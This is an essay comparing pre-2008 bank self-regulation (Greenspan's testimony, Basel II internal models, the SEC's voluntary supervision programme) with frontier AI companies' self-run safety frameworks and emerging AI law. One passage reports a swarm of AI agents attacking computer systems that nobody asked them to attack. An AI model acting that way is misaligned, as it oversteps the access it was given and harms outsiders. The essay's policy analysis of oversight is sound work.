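# What financial self-regulation before the 2008 crisis implies for AI companies' own risk frameworks

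## What Greenspan conceded in 2008, and how AI companies now judge their own risks

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each publish a safety framework that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Each company writes its own framework, runs most of the tests and ordinarily decides for itself whether a model is safe to release. This is self-regulation, which here means that firms, alone or together, set or enforce the rules on their own conduct. Critics compare it with finance before the 2008 crisis, when large banks calculated their own risks and the officials overseeing them trusted that no bank would knowingly ruin itself.

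Alan Greenspan was the most influential person to hold that trust. He chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, for 18 years until 2006. Andrews (2008) recalled in *Greenspan Concedes Error on Regulation* that lawmakers doted on him in those years and markets jumped at his words. On 23 October 2008, five weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, he testified to a House committee about what had gone wrong.

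### The testimony of 23 October 2008

A bank that lends to another firm has a reason to watch it closely, because the bank loses money if the firm fails. The bank also knows the business. Greenspan called this counterparty surveillance and had thought it did most of what people expect a regulator to do. *The Financial Crisis and the Role of Federal Regulators* (2010), the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's official record of the hearing, shows the committee's chairman, Henry Waxman, reading some of Greenspan's past statements back to him. In 1994 Greenspan had told Congress that nothing about federal regulation made it superior to market regulation. Earlier in 2008 he had written that bank loan officers know far more about their counterparties than bank regulators do.

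When Waxman asked where the mistake lay, Greenspan replied that he had presumed self-interest made banks "best capable of protecting their own shareholders and their equity in the firms". He had told the committee earlier that he was in "shocked disbelief". The admission was narrower than its later fame suggests. It concerned shareholders, the people a bank has the strongest reason to protect, and left out home buyers and taxpayers.

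In Greenspan's account, lenders made subprime mortgages (home loans to people with poor credit) and sold them to securitizers, firms that pooled the loans and sold shares of the pool to investors around the world. These sales happened so quickly that many lenders and securitizers believed their shareholders' money was never at risk, so they had no incentive to check the quality of the loans. At the hearing, he proposed a law requiring every securitizer to keep a meaningful part of the securities it issues.

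He also admitted that the statistical models banks used to measure their risks were generally based on data from only the previous two decades, which he called "a period of euphoria". He thought capital requirements would have been much higher if the banks had also fitted the models to periods of stress. (A capital requirement is the minimum share of a bank's funding that must come from its owners, so that losses fall on them first.) The two failures are independent. A bank whose managers cared only about its long-run survival would still have underestimated its risks if its model used data only from good years.

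Greenspan's concessions were limited. When Waxman asked whether he had been wrong to oppose regulating derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, he answered "Partially". He maintained that contracts on interest rates and currencies were working well and that only credit default swaps, which pay out when a borrower defaults, had serious problems. He also did not accept that he should have used the Federal Reserve's powers against predatory lending when Edward Gramlich, one of its governors, raised the matter with him around 2000. He had doubted that doing so would succeed, and had assumed that a subcommittee of the board would bring proposals if it thought them necessary. He said he had found a "flaw" in his picture of how the world works, but did not know how significant or permanent it was.

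Greenspan's testimony is good evidence that a leading believer in self-interest lost some of that belief, but it is weaker evidence about what caused the crisis. Tom Davis, the senior Republican at the hearing, blamed a patchwork of regulators whose view was too narrow, along with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies.

Greenspan had a fuller remedy by the spring of 2010. Greenspan (2010), writing for the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, found that private risk management and official regulation had both failed to set adequate levels of capital. From this he concluded, in the abstract of *The Crisis*, that regulations which require a forecast are "likely to fail". The priority should be more capital, more liquidity and more collateral, for banks and for the lenders outside the banking system. The reasoning is simple enough. An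 official who has to spot the bubble in advance will often miss it, whereas a thick layer of owners' money absorbs a loss whether or not anyone saw the loss coming. (The same abstract clears monetary policy, Greenspan's own responsibility for 18 years, of having caused the bubble. Readers may want to discount that part.)

### Three ways self-interest can fail

How much of this carries over to AI depends on why self-interest failed, and there are at least three possible reasons.

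People inside a firm may gain from risks that ruin it, even when everyone involved is competent and well informed. Suppose a trade earns a bank $100 million in nine years out of ten and loses $2 billion in the tenth, and the trader takes a tenth of each year's gain but pays back nothing after a loss. On average, the trader makes $9 million a year while the bank loses $110 million a year, before bonuses. Tim Rutten raised this objection within days of the hearing in his Los Angeles Times column *What the oracle didn’t see*, where he wondered whether Greenspan had really believed that powerful people with a chance to make a fortune would put their firms' interests ahead of their own.

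A firm may also protect itself well and still ignore harm to others. Its owners can lose only what they invested, so they ignore any damage beyond that sum unless a court or a law makes them count it. In AI, that damage could be large. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), discusses an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most of the people harmed would own no part of the company responsible.

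The remaining possibility is that a careful firm loses out to its competitors. If one company delays a model by three months and its rivals do not, it loses customers and staff, and the public is hardly safer because the rivals' models are out anyway. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, yet each does better by going fast whatever the others do. Amodei calls this a race to the bottom, but he also thinks competition can spread responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes recruits who choose Anthropic because of such a practice, after which other companies become much more interested in it. He likens the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. Greenspan used to hold a fairly similar view of banks, but Amodei does not think the invisible hand is sufficient and asks for legislation as well.

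Greenspan's admission concerns the first of these failures, in which a firm does not protect its own shareholders. The case for outside control of AI companies rests mainly on the other two, harm to outsiders and pressure from rivals, and would stand even if every AI company protected its shareholders perfectly. The testimony still lends that case some indirect support, because protecting shareholders was the easiest thing to expect of a bank's self-interest, and if self-interest failed there, it is hard to see why anyone should rely on it to protect outsiders. This removes a presumption in the companies' favour, but showing that a particular AI company is taking too much risk still requires evidence about that company.

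### How a safety framework works

The frameworks differ in vocabulary and detail, but the sequence is much the same in all of them. Take biological weapons as the example.

1. The company names a threat: someone with little training uses the model to make a dangerous pathogen.
2. It sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the threat becomes serious. This might be the point at which the model gives a person with basic scientific training real help that they could not get from a search engine.
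3. It tests the model. Staff put expert questions to it, set it practical tasks, and sometimes compare people who work with the model against people who work without it. Outside evaluators may run tests of their own, usually at the company's invitation.
4. If the model reaches the threshold, or comes too close for comfort, the company applies safeguards. These include filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security around the model's weights, the file of numbers that a thief would need in order to run the model.
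5. Senior leaders read the results and decide whether to release.

The company is the main actor at every step, and it also writes the public account of what it did. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, yet Amodei conceded in his September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, read this as an admission that a long report is not necessarily a complete one.

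Greenspan's second admission fits this procedure better than his first. Thresholds, tests and safeguards depend on forecasts that danger starts at a given level of ability, that a test would reveal that ability if the model had it, and that a filter will hold against attackers who have not tried yet. The banks' data came from good years, and an AI company's data have the same weakness because they come from models that have not so far caused a catastrophe. Good intentions do not fix this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A framework makes the same assumption if it has no provision for measurements that turn out to be wrong even though everyone did their job.

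Companies no longer always take the last step alone. In June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down two models, Fable 5 and Mythos, after Amazon warned officials of a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). By July both OpenAI and Anthropic had obtained the government's go-ahead before releasing their newest models widely. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) describes a scramble behind the scenes, so the process fell short of bank supervision, in which officials have continuing access to a firm and settled powers to demand information and order changes.

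### What the law requires

California has gone furthest among US states. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The statute lets each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards, so a company that follows a weak framework still complies.

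New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. It places the oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers.

The European Union's AI Act has legally required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine them since August 2026. The Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025 is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to write a framework, keep to it and send it to the Commission's AI Office. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, but Meta refused.

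None of these laws requires a company to get an official's approval before release. Companies still write their own frameworks, but the laws let governments enforce them, whereas the first frameworks in 2023 were voluntary.

The main federal instrument is a voluntary accord that President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list among its steps internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. US law has required much the same of listed companies' financial reporting since the Enron scandal. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

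### The companies ask for limits

The position of the AI companies in late 2026 has no close parallel in banking before the crisis. Amodei published his first essay on 12 September, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed its direction within nine hours. Amodei proposed three steps. In the first, Anthropic would act alone and give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have; he cited the supervisors who sit inside banks as a precedent. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. (Competitors who agree to hold back a product can violate competition law.) The third step was an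 agreement with authoritarian governments, chiefly China's.

A second round of statements came on 30 November. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Amodei now wanted Congress to consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, government authority to block training or release, and a 60-to-90-day pause before a company may use a new model to help develop the next one. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, saw "no path forward without regulation". Congress had passed no AI regulation in the eleven weeks since the first essay.

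The companies have slowed down a little on their own, which qualifies their claim that they cannot. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman promised in September that OpenAI would not wait for Congress. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the first and longest stage of building one, by at least six weeks. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on everyone, so Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter of what it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. The gap is roughly what one would expect if competition punishes careful firms.

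David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, reads Amodei's plan less charitably, as a bid for regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the firms it oversees instead of the public. He argues that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a large company can absorb and a small one cannot. In September he had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to prove him wrong by slowing down voluntarily. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that the race to the bottom is real but points out that Anthropic was winning it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public, when its chief executive proposed to set the pace. The six-week delay is only weak evidence against Sacks's view, because it is short and a company in the lead can bear it.

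The contrast with finance holds even on the suspicious reading. Before 2008, senior officials argued against new rules. Waxman's committee heard that John Snow, as Treasury secretary, had opposed regulating energy derivatives, arguing that government rules could undermine private firms' monitoring of one another. In 2026, AI companies are telling Congress that such monitoring will not be enough.

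By then, financial firms shared in their own regulation in three ways. Under Basel II, a 2004 international agreement, approved banks used their own statistical models of risk, called internal models, to help set their capital requirements. From the same year, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that regulates securities markets, supervised large investment banks that volunteered for supervision. Stockbrokers answered to an industry body with power over its members, which since 2007 has been the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA.

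## Basel II: banks that calculated their own capital requirements

Under the 1988 agreement that Basel II replaced, a bank needed as much capital for a loan to a nearly bankrupt company as for a loan to a sound one. Almost all ordinary mortgages also counted as equally risky. This rewarded banks for selling their safest loans and keeping the risky ones, which paid more interest and needed no more capital. Supervisors wanted requirements that followed risk, but banks knew far more about their loans than officials did. Weber (2010), in *New Governance, Financial Regulation, and Challenges to Legitimacy*, describes internal models as a way to deal with this problem, because officials who could not measure a complex bank's risk from outside would use the bank's own measurements. Weber also thinks the method left officials open to regulatory capture.

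Banks estimated how risky their borrowers were, but the Basel Committee, the international group of banking supervisors that wrote Basel II, set the formula that converted those estimates into capital requirements.

### From a mortgage to a capital requirement

A bank approved to use its own estimates first grouped similar mortgages into pools, based on the type of borrower, the size of the loan relative to the house's value, and whether payments were late. It then estimated two numbers for each pool.

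The probability of default (PD) is the share of borrowers who will default within a year. If a pool has 10,000 borrowers and about 100 of them default in an average year, the PD is 1%. The bank needed at least five years of data and could not use a PD below 0.03%.

Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the debt that the bank never recovers. If a borrower owes $200,000 and the bank gets back $150,000 by selling the house, the LGD is 25%. Houses sell for less in a recession, so the bank had to estimate LGD for a downturn.

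For mortgages, the Basel formula works in two steps. The first gives D, the share of borrowers who default in a terrible year, so bad that only one year in a thousand should be worse:

D = N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)]

The second gives K, the capital the bank needs per dollar lent:

K = LGD × (D − PD)

N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. R is a correlation that measures how far borrowers' fortunes move together with the economy, and the Committee fixed it at 0.15 for mortgages. The second step subtracts PD because the bank should already cover an average year's losses from interest and provisions.

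For $100 million of mortgages with an LGD of 25% and a PD of 1%, the part in square brackets comes to −1.225. N of that is 11.0%, which is the share of borrowers who default in the formula's terrible year. The bank loses $2.76 million in that year. The capital requirement is that loss minus the $0.25 million the bank expected to lose anyway, or about $2.51 million.

If the bank instead estimates the PD at 0.5%, the default rate in the terrible year drops to 6.7% and the capital requirement falls to about $1.56 million, a 38% cut for the same loans. Halving the LGD would reduce the requirement more, by exactly half. At the minimum PD of 0.03%, the same $100 million of loans would require only about $180,000 in capital, compared with $4 million under the 1988 rules.

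The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) acknowledges that banks "have an incentive to minimise the capital they hold", and gives errors in the banks' estimates as one reason for the strict one-in-a-thousand standard. This safety margin works well against honest mistakes, which partly cancel out across many pools, but less well if the mistakes all favour the bank.

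The main protection against such mistakes was the supervisor, who had to approve a bank's method before the bank could use it. The bank had to show that its model predicted well, test it regularly against actual outcomes, and document the circumstances in which it did not work. For corporate loans, someone with nothing to gain from the loan had to assign or approve the rating. If a bank did not meet these requirements, the supervisor could demand more capital or reconsider the bank's permission to use the model.

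### What was in force when the crisis began

US commercial banks were not setting their own capital requirements for mortgages under Basel II before the 2008 crisis, although some accounts blame the agreement for letting American banks do so. The Basel Committee published the agreement in June 2004. According to the text published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), banks could use the simpler internal models for credit risk from the end of 2006 and the advanced ones from the end of 2007. The European Union followed that timetable. US regulators issued their final rule only in December 2007, months after the crisis had begun, and then made banks run the new calculation alongside the old one. No US bank used the new calculation to set its actual requirement until 2014.

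Even in Europe, the models had little time to lower capital requirements before the crisis. In the first year, a bank's requirement could not fall below 95% of its level under the old rules. That limit then dropped to 90%, and then to 80%. A European bank that adopted the simpler models at the start of 2007 could therefore cut its requirement by at most 5% that year.

The Basel Committee had, however, allowed models of trading risk since a 1996 amendment, which it later incorporated into *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (2006). US commercial banks were using them well before the crisis, and the largest investment banks used Basel-style models under the SEC's programme. Greenspan's complaint about models fitted to good years applies to these trading-risk models.

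### Did banks shade their estimates?

A bank shades an estimate when it reports less risk than it believes it has. Shading is hard to prove because a bank whose loans go bad may have been unlucky. Three studies found ways to distinguish shading from bad luck.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016) studied German loan records in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. German banks moved their loans onto internal models in stages, so in the same year a bank's estimated probability of default affected its capital requirement for some loans but not for others. For loans under the models, the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rate. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the risk but left it out of the estimates they gave their supervisor. An unexpected recession could explain the low estimates, but not the higher interest.

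*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared different banks' estimates of the same borrower's probability of default (PD). The comparison was possible because large US corporate loans often come from several banks lending together, and each bank makes its own estimate. Banks with less capital tended to report lower PDs. The difference could reach one percentage point across a portfolio, enough to improve the capital ratio on a typical set of loans by up to a third. Innocent disagreement would not vary with how much capital each bank had, though the comparison cannot show which bank was right about a given borrower.

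*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, by Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), examines banks' trading risk. Each bank reports a loss that it should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, or about 0.6 times a quarter if its model is sound. When a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded the reported figure substantially more often in the following quarter. The effect was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most need the figure to be accurate.

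I find the German result the most damaging of the three, because supervisors had approved those models.

 

Approval did not stop the shading, so an AI regulator that did no more than approve companies' testing methods should not expect it to.

### The case for models, and the floor beneath them

Abolishing internal models would bring back the problem with the 1988 rules, which required banks to hold the same capital against safe and risky loans. It might also make banks more alike. If they all use the regulator's risk weights, the same assets will have low capital requirements at every bank, and banks will buy and sell them together. Banks may be giving up their models anyway. *FRTB internal models in fight for survival*, from the trade publication Risk.net, describes large lenders considering whether to abandon them under the latest rules.

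The rule most responsible for this is the output floor, which the Basel Committee agreed in 2017. It makes shading less profitable even if no one detects it. A bank's total risk-weighted assets (the capital from the formula multiplied by 12.5) under its own models may not fall below 72.5% of the total under the standard calculation. Basel II's standard calculation required $2.8 million for the $100 million of mortgages above, so a floor on that basis would be $2.03 million. For a bank that held nothing else, cutting the PD from 1% to 0.5% would then save $0.48 million instead of $0.95 million, and cutting it further would save nothing more.

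The European Union began phasing in the floor at 50% in January 2025 and is due to raise it to 72.5% in 2030. Britain plans to start in January 2027 and finish in 2030 as well. The United States has had a stricter version since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, in which large banks that use models must also meet the requirement under the standard calculation.

### Who approves an AI company's method?

Under its own safety framework, an AI company tests its own risk and benefits from a low result, as banks did under Basel II. But regulators set the standard for banks and approved their methods, while AI companies do both themselves.

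| | Bank under Basel II | Frontier AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the threshold | The Basel Committee | The company |
| Runs the test | The bank | The company, sometimes with outside evaluators |
| Gains from a low result | The bank, which needs less capital | The company, which avoids costly safeguards or delay |
| Approves the method | A government supervisor | The company's executives |

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. They then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to look after the public interest. Outside review is required only if the trust asks for it, or if a risk report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. The evaluator METR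 has reviewed part of one report. Each year an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

No government body has a role over AI companies like the bank supervisor's over banks. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the laws in California, New York and the EU leave verification to the companies. The US government's informal clearance of new models in 2026 applied to particular releases and did not commit the government to accepting any company's testing methods.

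In one of Gallagher's cases, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework in August 2025 that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, on the grounds that the limit did not apply to coding models. A bank that wanted such an exemption under Basel II would have had to ask its supervisor for it. A later xAI model scored 49%, but one result just under the limit proves nothing.

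### Anthropic's change and the competitor clauses

Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework implied that the company would pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0 dropped this implied commitment. Anthropic (2026) explained that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the federal government was moving slowly, and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. The new version keeps the existing safeguards and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

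Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason that a bank supervisor would recognise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", because declaring otherwise could have forced a pause that badly damaged the company. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but his account of the pressure deserves more weight than that judgement because it counts against his own employer.

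Banking regulators faced the same pressure. They continued to require more capital when a bank's risk estimate was high, but limited how far a low estimate could reduce the requirement. Anthropic mostly removed the consequences of a high risk estimate. Karnofsky expects this to make honest reporting easier, and he is probably right, since a bank would have no reason to understate a loan's probability of default (PD) if the estimate did not affect its capital. But the bank would also hold no extra capital against a risky loan. A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, were also worried at first, but came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic was unlikely to keep.

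The old framework already contained an exception. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that, as of October 2025, at least six companies' frameworks considered risk relative to competitors' models. This could let a company weaken its safeguards if a rival released a similar model with weaker ones. OpenAI could do so only if the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it had to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI and Anthropic both reasoned that strict safeguards on one model achieve little when a similar model is available without them.

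That is a fair point about a terrorist, who needs only one unguarded model, but it is weaker for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice. The company also has to judge a rival's model and safeguards from outside, when Anthropic has trouble judging even its own models. Williams and colleagues also warn that a series of small increases in risk can add up. Banks had no such clause, so a bank could not use a competitor's inadequate capital as a reason to ask for a lower requirement.

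Anthropic has since reversed the way its clause works. It now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors can make that case and it has not yet matched them. Its default commitment is weaker than before, but becomes stricter when those competitors meet that standard.

### Basel-style buffers for AI

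*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes an equivalent of bank capital for the AI systems that companies use internally. The buffers are restrictions instead of money: isolating a model from networks, limiting its tools, slowing its deployment or auditing it more often. Three scores determine how strict the restrictions are.

The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk, multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.4 would score a fifth of its compute. The second counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by the experts' independence and access. An hour with full access to the model's internals counts in full, and an hour through an ordinary public interface counts as 0.2. Mehta calls these weights placeholders. The third measures how consistently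 the model behaves safely under attack and on long tasks.

The autonomy scale has a flaw similar to that of the competitor clauses. It measures each model against the most autonomous system in the industry, so a model's score falls when a rival releases something more autonomous, even though the model is just as dangerous as before. Mehta's design partly compensates with a separate index that tightens everyone's restrictions when capabilities rise quickly.

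Mehta expects companies to game the scores as banks gamed theirs, and proposes standard scoring tables, outside audits, and publication of both the company's score and the standard one. The tables are meant to work like the output floor, but regulators could base the floor's standard calculation on decades of loan losses, and nobody has comparable data for AI.

Mehta acknowledges other limits, mainly that AI capability has no balance sheet. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its owners' capital, which gives an auditor something to check, but no such equation exists for what a model can do. Lenders and trading partners also do not constantly reprice an AI company's risk. Capabilities change within weeks or months, while credit cycles take years, and no central bank can step in after a dangerous system has spread. Mehta accepts that the scores could give false assurance and wants to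 test them in pilot exercises first.

### Does the evidence of shading carry over?

An AI company gains from a low result much as a bank does, and Karnofsky's account confirms that people inside one company felt that incentive. But the size of the effect in banking can't be applied to AI companies, because no formula connects their test scores to a probability of harm. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that capability scores are only inputs to an estimate of risk. AI companies have measured capabilities but have not yet estimated the risk, like a bank that knows a borrower's income but has not yet worked out the PD.

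Skewed risk estimates are also harder to detect at AI companies. The German study checked banks' estimates against defaults, and the trading study checked them against daily losses. AI companies have no record of catastrophes to check against, and even experiments may not settle the matter. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models help with dangerous biology, and the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. A company could therefore skew its results for years without anyone proving it, and even an honest company would struggle to show that its results weren't skewed.

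However, Plosser and Santos's method requires only two assessments of the same thing, so it can be used without waiting for catastrophes. An outside team could test the same models as the company's staff, with the same access, and publish its results separately. If the company's estimates of danger were consistently lower, and the gap widened when a model neared a threshold that would be expensive to cross, that would be evidence that the company was shading its estimates, much like the evidence against the banks. Such a pattern would be visible only across many models and several companies. Amodei's offer to give outside evaluators the same access as employees would be a start at one company.

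## The SEC's voluntary supervision of investment banks, 2004 to 2008

In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme. The Wall Street investment banks Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley joined it, agreeing to let the SEC inspect them, much as Amodei now offers to let evaluators inspect Anthropic. By the end of September 2008, Lehman was bankrupt, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell themselves to commercial banks, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had turned to the Federal Reserve for supervision.

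### Why the banks volunteered

No US agency had clear authority over these firms as a whole. The SEC regulated their broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that trade securities, but not the parent companies or most other affiliates.

The European Union wanted a regulator to supervise each investment bank's whole corporate group. A US firm without such a supervisor faced extra capital charges in Europe, or might have had to set up a separate holding company there. This was one of two reasons the banks joined the SEC's program, according to *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), an audit by the SEC's Office of Inspector General that Senator Charles Grassley requested after Bear Stearns collapsed.

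The other reason was capital. A broker-dealer must hold a minimum amount of net capital, which is roughly its net worth minus a deduction for each asset that might lose value. These deductions were normally fixed percentages. Under the SEC's *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2004), a firm that joined could calculate them with its own models, much as banks did under the Basel rules.

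In return, the parent company let SEC staff inspect its books. It reported a capital ratio for the whole group and had to warn the SEC if the ratio was likely to fall below 10%. It also had to keep enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a year without unsecured loans.

About 25 people ran the programme. A team of three monitored each firm, mainly through meetings and informal conversations with its employees. Seven inspectors covered all five firms, and their office had no head at the time of the audit.

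### What the staff saw at Bear Stearns

Bear Stearns was the smallest of the five and had bet heavily on mortgages. In the week of 10 March 2008, rumours spread that it was running out of cash, and lenders refused to renew its loans even against high-quality collateral. By Sunday it had agreed to sell itself to JPMorgan Chase, with financial support from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

Bear met the programme's capital and liquidity standards throughout. It needed $5 billion in liquid assets and had $21 billion early that month. But the SEC's liquidity test assumed that a firm could always borrow against good collateral. Bear's managers were more realistic about a crisis than the SEC was. They had doubted this assumption since at least November 2006, when they began arranging committed loans in case it proved wrong.

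On mortgages, the SEC staff had the right worries but did little about them. The SEC Office of Inspector General found the following:

| What SEC staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|
| Bear's mortgage holdings had grown for years and sometimes exceeded its own internal limits | Made no effort to limit them |
| Bear had borrowed heavily against little capital | Did not make it borrow less |
| Bear's risk managers were short-staffed, lacked mortgage expertise and were slow to update their models | Discussed the problems but did not push hard for a remedy |
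| Trouble at a Bear subsidiary in 2006 involved the same kinds of risk that soon caused the subprime crisis | Did not make Bear plan for a subprime collapse or reduce its exposure |

The review of Bear's mortgage models should have been finished before the subprime crisis broke in early 2007, but it was still under way when the firm collapsed.

The SEC also neglected routine work. It admitted four of the five firms before it had finished inspecting them. In March 2007 Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, began moving the inspections from one office to another, and 18 months later the new office had not completed any. Each office thought the other was responsible for following up on problems that earlier inspections had found. The 2004 rule required outside auditors to check each firm's risk controls, but SEC staff let the firms' own internal auditors do it.

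Bear Stearns used its value-at-risk figures, its estimates of likely trading losses, "more for regulatory reporting than for internal risk management". An AI company could likewise run safety tests for its published reports while its executives make decisions on other grounds.

The SEC division that ran the programme accepted most of the recommendations but called the audit fundamentally flawed. It complained that the outside expert had spent only three hours with its staff, that nobody had interviewed its senior managers, and that the auditors had treated informal notes as final conclusions. It argued that it had built a ten-foot levee where international standards asked for eight, but was hit by a fifteen-foot storm surge. The inspector general did not claim that the SEC's lapses caused Bear's collapse, and many firms with other supervisors also failed that year. These are fair points about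 the cause of the collapse, but they don't explain why 18 months passed without a finished inspection.

### Was the trouble that it was voluntary?

Cox closed the programme on 26 September 2008, the day after the audit came out. By then the SEC was no longer the main supervisor of any large investment bank. In his reply to the audit, Cox wrote that the programme's fundamental flaw was that "voluntary regulation does not work". Congress had never given the SEC explicit authority over the parent companies, so the agency could not compel them to report their capital, hold liquid assets or limit their borrowing. A firm could leave at any time, which Cox's staff said caused tension whenever the SEC wanted stricter terms.

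The audit supports only part of this explanation, which conveniently places the blame on Congress. A firm that left would have lost its favourable capital treatment and faced the European restrictions again, so the threat to leave was probably weaker than Cox implied. His staff also told the auditors that they had always believed they could make a parent company raise capital or shrink its balance sheet. The inspector general's expert found no evidence that the staff had required or even pressed Bear to raise capital before March 2008. If they were right about their powers, they had a remedy they did not use. The SEC also did not need a new law to finish its inspections.

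### The claim about leverage

In the popular account, the 2004 rule let the banks' leverage jump from 12 to 1 to more than 30 to 1. Lee Pickard, a former SEC official, wrote in August 2008 that the old rules had limited a broker-dealer's debt to about 12 times its net capital. In October the New York Times reported that Bear Stearns's leverage had climbed to 33 to 1 after the rule changed. Several well-known economists and legal scholars then repeated the story.

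But the two numbers measure different things. The old test limited a broker-dealer's unsecured debt to 15 times its net capital, with a warning at 12 times. The figure of 33 is the ratio of the whole group's assets to its shareholders' equity, which the SEC had never limited. The large broker-dealers also weren't subject to the old test. They used an alternative that required net capital of at least 2% of what their customers owed them.

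In *Reading About the Financial Crisis* (2012), a review of 21 books, the MIT financial economist Andrew Lo quotes a 2009 speech by Erik Sirri, who had run the SEC division in charge of the supervision program. Sirri said the agency "did not undo any leverage restrictions in 2004". Lo also cites figures from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 1998, three of the four investment banks it examined had leverage of at least 28 to 1, higher than their leverage in 2006.

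So the usual version of the claim is wrong. Kwak (2012), in *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?*, agrees that the permitted ratio stayed the same but points out that the method of counting capital changed. The SEC had estimated that firms using their own models would cut their capital deductions by about 40% on average.

Suppose a broker-dealer has a net worth of $10 billion and deductions of $5 billion, which leaves $5 billion of net capital. Cutting the deductions by 40%, to $3 billion, raises net capital to $7 billion, although the firm owns the same assets as before. If $5 billion was enough, the parent can move the other $2 billion into a different business. At 30 to 1 leverage, that would support $60 billion of new assets.

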